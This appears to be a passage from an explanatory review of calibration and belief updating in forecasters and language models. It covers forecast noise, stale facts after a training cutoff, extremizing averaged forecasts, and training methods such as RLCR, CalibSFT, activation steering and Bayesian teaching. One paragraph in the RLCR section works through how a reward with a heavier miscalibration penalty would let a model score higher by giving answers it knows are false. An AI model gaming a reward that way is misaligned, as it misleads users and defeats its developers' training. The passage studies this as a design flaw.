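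A company could have its system forecast from scratch every day using the latest news. This might be sensible, since a model that can't see its earlier answer can't anchor on it, but it adds noise. Suppose someone runs Gemini 3.1 Pro five times a day on a market question and averages the answers, and nothing happens for 100 days. Based on the spread Murphy measured, random day-to-day differences would produce about 0.35 of movement without the written record and only about 0.04 with it. A forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly should average no more than 0.25 of movement over the life of the question.

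To a user, these random changes would look like reactions to news. Good Judgment describes a possibly similar case in a Financial Times test of an AI system's interest-rate forecasts. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters stayed at 100% while the AI's forecast fluctuated below 90% before converging with theirs. One correct forecast doesn't prove that 100% was justified, and the AI may have been following the markets, which it cited heavily in its explanations.

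Conditional questions come closer to testing whether forecasters revise their forecasts. Asking how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the election is like asking what the forecaster would say after learning that the party had won. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions in about 2025, and the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The AIs seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question was, so they might have done better if the event had actually happened and they had read about it.

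Researchers could test revision more cleanly in AI systems than in people. According to the Hindustan Times, developers can wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of past data, and rerun the same question with different information. Researchers could therefore add or remove a single news story and measure how much the forecast changes. By repeating this across many questions with known outcomes, they could check whether forecasts made with the story were more accurate, and whether larger revisions would have improved accuracy, as Atanasov and colleagues did for human forecasters.

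### Facts that go out of date

A forecasting system can make up for old training data by searching the web, but a chatbot that answers from memory can be out of date on any fact that has changed since its training cutoff, the last date covered by its training text. It may also state outdated facts as confidently as when they were true.

A model could allow for this without learning anything new about the world, if it knows the date. Take the earlier example of the chief executive who resigned after a model's training. Suppose the model was rightly 99% sure at its cutoff who ran the company, and that one chief executive in ten leaves each year. Two years later, its confidence should be

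0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 80%

A model that still gives 99% confidence is overconfident by an average of 19 points on questions like this, even though its memory is accurate. For facts that can't change, such as a company's founding date, 99% would still be right. To be calibrated, a model must therefore account for which facts change and how quickly. This overconfidence matters because a model that assigns 99% to its answer may not search for newer information.

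The same error affects how a model updates when a document contradicts its memory. Suppose the user supplies an article from last month that names a new chief executive, and such an article is 120 times more likely to exist if the company has changed its leader than if it hasn't. A model that had lowered its confidence in the old name to 80% should now be 97% sure that the new name is right. A model that had stayed at 99% would reach only 55%, even if it gave the article its full weight. Its prior would be the cause, though it would look as if the model distrusted the article.

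To tell these faults apart, a researcher would need to give the model today's date and ask for its confidence before and after showing it the article. If its confidence starts at 99%, it has failed to allow for the time that has passed. If its confidence starts at 80% and rises only to 85%, it has underweighted the article. EvolveCast used roughly this procedure for forecasts and included the date in both prompts, but its coarse scale and rescaled benchmark make the size of the changes hard to judge.

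The date of the document matters as well. An article from five years before the model's training cutoff that names an earlier chief executive doesn't conflict with the model's memory, so it shouldn't make the model less confident. If the article has no date, the model has to allow for it being either older or newer than what it learned in training. Simply training a model to defer to documents would therefore replace outdated answers from memory with outdated answers from old documents.

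Resistance to false notes, like those Ni put in prompts, also doesn't show that a model will handle real news well. A model that always trusted its memory would do perfectly on false notes about things it knew, but would get every change since its training cutoff wrong. A fair test would mix accurate recent articles with outdated and false ones and check the model's calibration across all of them.

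## What makes people and models update better and state better confidence?

A remedy can change the confidence that people or models state, how they use evidence, or both. In the bag task, if an observer gives every chip half its proper weight, correcting her stated number can be enough. An observer who hasn't seen the latest chip may already be calibrated, so to improve she has to look at the chip.

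Temperature scaling changes only a model's stated confidence, while letting the model reason or run code can help it use the evidence in the prompt better. Training could do both, but people and models may learn something that works only on the kind of question they practiced.

### Training and feedback for people

In the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament, an hour of training improved the accuracy of randomly chosen participants by roughly 8% to 10%. In a 2016 paper, Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained forecasters over the tournament's four years and found gains of 6% to 11%. For a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.36 on the tournament's scale, a 10% gain lowers the score to about 0.32, which is a large improvement for an hour of training but leaves most of the error.

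The lessons were meant to improve how participants used evidence as well as their final estimates, but the organizers tested them all together, so it's hard to tell which lessons worked. Participants also forecast only one sort of event, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to tasks such as medical diagnosis.

In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether feedback helps. People gave 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback on their calibration. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Such quick learning suggests that people mostly adjusted the probabilities they stated, since learning to judge evidence better would probably take longer.

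Feedback has to be plentiful as well as quick. Suppose a woman says she is 90% sure of each answer but is right 80% of the time. In ten answers she will make about two errors instead of one, and a calibrated person would make at least two about a quarter of the time. In 100 answers she will make about 20 errors, and a calibrated person would make 20 or more only about once in 500 such sets. A weather forecaster can collect 100 results in a season, but an economist who makes one forecast a year can't collect that many in a career. Even plentiful feedback doesn't always work, as the expert who predicted film attendance showed.

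### Why averaged forecasts need a push

The average of many forecasts is usually too close to 50%. Researchers can correct this by pushing the average toward 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing.

Averaging forecasts can make a group underconfident when its members have different evidence. Suppose a bag is equally likely to contain 80% red chips or 20% red chips, and three forecasters each see a different chip from it. All three chips are red, so each forecaster correctly gives an 80% chance that the bag is mostly red, and their average is also 80%. But together the three chips make the odds 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, so the group should be at 98%. On the log-odds scale, averaging divides the group's total evidence by three, and multiplying the average by three restores it.

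The right multiplier depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. The next table gives expected Brier scores for this group, first when they see three different chips and then when they all see the same one.

| Forecast | Different chips | Same chip |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Average of the log odds | 0.119 | 0.160 |
| Average multiplied by three | 0.085 | 0.194 |

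Extremizing, which moves a group's combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, can greatly improve the forecast when each person has seen different evidence, but can make it worse when everyone has seen the same evidence. A team that has already discussed its evidence should therefore need less extremizing than a group of people who haven't talked to each other.

Extremizing also corrects for evidence that everyone has seen but underused. If all three forecasters see the same chip and give it half its proper weight, they each say 67%, and doubling the log odds gives the correct 80%. A researcher who picks the multiplier from past results doesn't need to know which fault she is correcting. Underuse was probably the smaller fault among the tournament's forecasters, because making each person's changes 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%.

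In a 2014 paper on the tournament, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons to extremize average forecasts: unshared evidence and random error. Someone who should say 98% can be 20 points too low but only two points too high, so errors pull an average of probabilities toward the middle. They reported that extremized averages matched outcomes more closely.

Multiplying forecasters' log odds can't replace having them share their evidence. Suppose the three forecasters all see the same red chip, and each also sees a different blue one. They all say 50%, which has log odds of zero, so any multiplier leaves the forecast at 50%. Yet together they have seen one red chip and three blue ones, so they should be 94% confident in the mostly blue bag.

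### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Ordinary rewards for right answers give a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. *Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards*, or RLCR, is a method by Damani and coauthors that adds such a reason. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, the model states an answer and a confidence level, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score:

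reward = z − (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. With a stated confidence of 30%, a right answer scores 0.51 and a wrong one scores −0.09, for an average of 0.09. With a stated confidence of 100%, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, for an average of −0.4.

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

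p² − (c − p)²

The second term is the reward lost by misstating confidence. The first grows with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. That depends on how the reward weights correctness against calibration. If developers doubled the penalty for miscalibration, an answer with an honest 30% confidence would earn −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero, so the model could get a higher reward by giving answers it knew to be false.

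Wang and colleagues, cited earlier on overconfidence in small reasoning models, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on math problems. They tested it on eight sets of math questions and eight sets on other subjects, including trivia and reading. They also tested their own method, CalibSFT, which prepares a model for this kind of training. Each column gives the figure for math first, then the figure for other subjects.

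| Further training | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.45 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.31 / 0.50 |
| RLCR | 0.14 / 0.31 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.14 / 0.31 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.61 | 0.17 / 0.29 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.23 |

On math, RLCR lowered the model's confidence overall and also made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. On other subjects, AUROC hardly improved, and most of the gain in Brier score came from less extreme confidence levels. The resulting Brier score of 0.31 is still worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by saying 50% every time.

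### Teaching a model to use low numbers

Wang and colleagues think RLCR falls short because models start out giving nearly the same high confidence every time. Reinforcement learning compares several of a model's answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If a model gives 95% confidence in 98% of its answers and 30% in the rest, there is an 85% chance that none of eight answers includes the 30% figure. Training then has no example of the lower confidence to reward, even when 30% would be right.

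CalibSFT first gives the model practice with the whole range of confidence levels. The model answers each question 50 times to establish its success rate. Each answer then gets a confidence target halfway between that rate and its own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question with a 30% success rate, right answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%. These targets average 30% but teach the model to distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones.

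Without balancing, 61% of the confidence targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, because the model gets many questions always right or always wrong. The researchers therefore use equal numbers of examples for each target value. They train the model to imitate the reasoning only from correct answers, but the confidence targets from all answers.

On non-math subjects, CalibSFT alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model stated lower confidence, but its confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. Adding RLCR reversed the drop in AUROC. Wang and colleagues also tried CalibSFT before four other types of reinforcement learning that reward calibration. Averaged over all five types, starting with CalibSFT lowered ECE on non-math subjects from 0.32 to 0.18 without reducing average accuracy.

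A failed experiment supports the idea that models need examples of low confidence. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often its ten sampled answers to a question were right. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions for which the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all the confidence targets were therefore high, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli included the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions, and from 0.54 to 0.62 on multiple-choice questions from a test not used in training.

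That fix was not planned, so it needs replication. It also produced crude confidence estimates. The model almost always said 5% or 95%, but 22% of its answers were right when it said 5%, and 77% were right when it said 95%. Its accuracy on trivia also dropped by 7.5 percentage points.

### Changing the number from inside

Miao and Ungar adjusted a model's stated confidence without changing its weights. They had found one direction in the model's activations that tracks accuracy and another that controls stated confidence. For each question, a probe uses the first direction to predict the model's chance of success. The method then adds or subtracts enough of the second direction to make the model state that number on average. If the probe predicts 40% and the model would normally say 75%, the method lowers the model's stated confidence.

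On math problems, this reduced ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B, and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 7B. The errors for Llama and Mistral are the lowest of any remedy here, but the test was also easier because Miao and Ungar averaged 50 statements of confidence for each question and compared the average with the share of 50 solutions that were right. Someone who asks the model once gets a single statement, which may be less accurate.

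Steering changes the model's stated confidence but not its answers, because the model solves the problem in a separate run. The method makes the model report information it already has, but a developer could instead show users the probe's prediction. The main comparison leaves out this simpler option, so it is unclear how much steering adds.

The evidence on transfer is limited. A confidence direction found on math problems also raised and lowered stated confidence on trivia and other questions. But better calibration also requires the probe to estimate how far to shift confidence, and Miao and Ungar measured the improvement in calibration only on math.

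### Learning from an ideal Bayesian

None of these remedies teaches a model to respond to new evidence. Qiu and coauthors tried to do that in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Nature Communications, 2026). In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a user and then learned which one the user wanted. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The user's preferences stayed the same, so a good assistant should improve as it sees more choices.

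Qiu and coauthors trained the model to imitate an ideal Bayesian's guesses about which flight a user would choose, including early guesses that turned out to be wrong, rather than training it on the flights users actually chose. Suppose a user's first choice is both the cheapest flight and the one with the fewest stops. In the next round she must choose between a cheap flight with two stops and an expensive direct one. Her first choice doesn't show which she will prefer, so the correct answer depends partly on luck. Because the Bayesian's guess depends only on the evidence, it shows the model more clearly how to use that evidence.

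*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting models. The version of Gemma 2 9B trained to imitate the Bayesian agreed with the Bayesian's best recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' true choices. The original model was close to the one in three expected from guessing. This measure favors the first version, which was trained to imitate the Bayesian. But both trained versions did about as well after the researchers shuffled the evidence, so they had learned more than a response to a particular order.

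The researchers also read each model's beliefs about the user from its activations and calculated which flight those beliefs implied. For the model that had imitated the Bayesian, the calculation matched the ideal recommendation 86% of the time, barely more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the other model, the calculation matched 78% of the time and the model's own recommendations 69%, so its activations contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. When the researchers altered the beliefs inside the models, only the first model changed its recommendations roughly as it should. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have improved both the model's inferences about the user and its use of them.

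Training models to imitate an ideal Bayesian's recommendations doesn't necessarily improve their stated confidence. If the Bayesian is 60% sure that one flight is best, it recommends that flight every time, and a model that imitates only the recommendation may learn to give that flight a probability near 100%. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian did. Training models to imitate the Bayesian's probabilities for every flight might avoid this.

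### How far does the skill travel?

According to *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026), Qiu and coauthors reported that the skill transferred to new recommendation and shopping tasks. The model still had to infer someone's preferences from choices in those tasks, so the skill transferred to new products more than to a new kind of problem.

Li, Chang and Garcia tested a bigger change by training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses its own questions. They used three tasks. In the first, the model works out three hidden logic circuits by testing them 18 times. In the second, it asks a user to compare films and then recommends a new one. In the third, it guesses a secret word from letter-by-letter feedback. After training, the share of circuit sets the model solved rose from 0% to 93%, and the number of guesses it needed to find a word fell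 from 32 to 3.4.

Writing down beliefs helped the model on two of the puzzles. When the model imitated only the program's questions and final choices, it recommended the user's favorite unseen film 8.5% of the time. When it also learned to write the program's estimate of the user's tastes, that rose to 34.5%. The model trained without these estimates often asked useful questions but couldn't turn the answers into a good recommendation. Writing down beliefs made almost no difference on the circuits, where the test results are already part of the answer.

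The training did not transfer to new puzzles. Li and colleagues trained a model on each pair of the three puzzles and tested it on the third, using a common format so that unfamiliar instructions wouldn't explain a failure. The model never did better than the original, and in one case it did worse. It had learned a procedure for each puzzle rather than a general method for updating.

Better beliefs don't automatically produce better decisions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks for which they could calculate the correct probability: predicting an outcome from a table of past cases, forecasting hail, and judging from a doctor's notes whether a patient had an infection. They rewarded some versions for accurate probabilities, some for good decisions, and some for both.

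Training on probabilities mainly fixed errors in belief, and training on decisions mainly fixed errors in action. The model that learned to make good decisions hardly improved its stated probabilities, so it may have learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. A model can make either kind of error without the other. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of infection, and missing an infection is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the doctor should order more tests whenever the chance is above 20%. A model that estimates 25% is slightly off but still makes the right decision if it orders the tests. A model could also estimate 30% correctly and then wrongly send the patient home.

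Mixing the two kinds of reward improved both. The gains also held when Sun and colleagues changed the penalties for errors or let the model postpone a decision. But they trained a separate version of the model for each task and didn't test whether training it to forecast hail also improves its performance on tasks involving patients.

### Steadier beliefs

Training can also make a model's beliefs drift less when no new evidence arrives. *From Drift to Coherence* asked models the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, leaving the earlier answers in view. The models' probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Training the models to start with the probabilities they would otherwise have reached later greatly reduced the drift.

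Calibration improved less reliably. With five sample answers in the prompt, the trained Llama 3.1 8B had lower ECE than the original model on all three tests, including a drop from 0.25 to 0.16 on one of them. With one sample answer, ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.19 on another test. The researchers point out that steady beliefs needn't be calibrated, since a model can settle on a wrong probability. Their method also doesn't address how much a model should change its beliefs when it gets genuine new evidence.

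### Training on what happened next

Developers can use forecasting questions to reward models for using ordinary evidence, for which nobody can calculate a correct probability. They ask a model about an event, wait for the outcome or use one that has already happened, and score the forecast. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), for example, Qwen3-32B makes four separate forecasts for each event, and training favors those with lower log loss, the measure used in pretraining.

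A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was well calibrated. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% scores better than a forecast of 70% seven times in ten. The 70% forecast scores better on average only because the 90% forecast does so much worse when the event doesn't happen. A model therefore needs many questions to learn that 70% was right. It also needs questions whose answers it hasn't already seen, and Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that resolved questions may appear in a model's original training data.

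*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small Qwen3.5 model on about 2,100 questions, letting it search for information before it answered. Its calibration error fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when it could see the market's price for each event. In a run with no price and no searching, the error fell from 0.170 to 0.103, a slightly larger percentage improvement. Because calibration improved even when the model couldn't look anything up, much of the benefit seems to come from stating better probabilities.

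Training on forecasting may also improve calibration on other subjects. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on a large set of questions written from daily news. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025, and they report that its calibration also improved on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This is a wider transfer than Li and colleagues found for Bayesian puzzles. A habit of stating moderate confidence may transfer more easily than a method for weighing evidence, because most models are overconfident on most subjects.

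Developers could teach a model to revise more directly by scoring its forecasts on the same question at several dates, instead of scoring one forecast per question. The model would see only the news available on each date, and its best forecast would be the correct probability given that news. A model that revised too little, too much or too late would therefore lose points. Developers would need to test it on whole subjects left out of training, to check that it had learned to respond to news and not just how often certain kinds of events happen.
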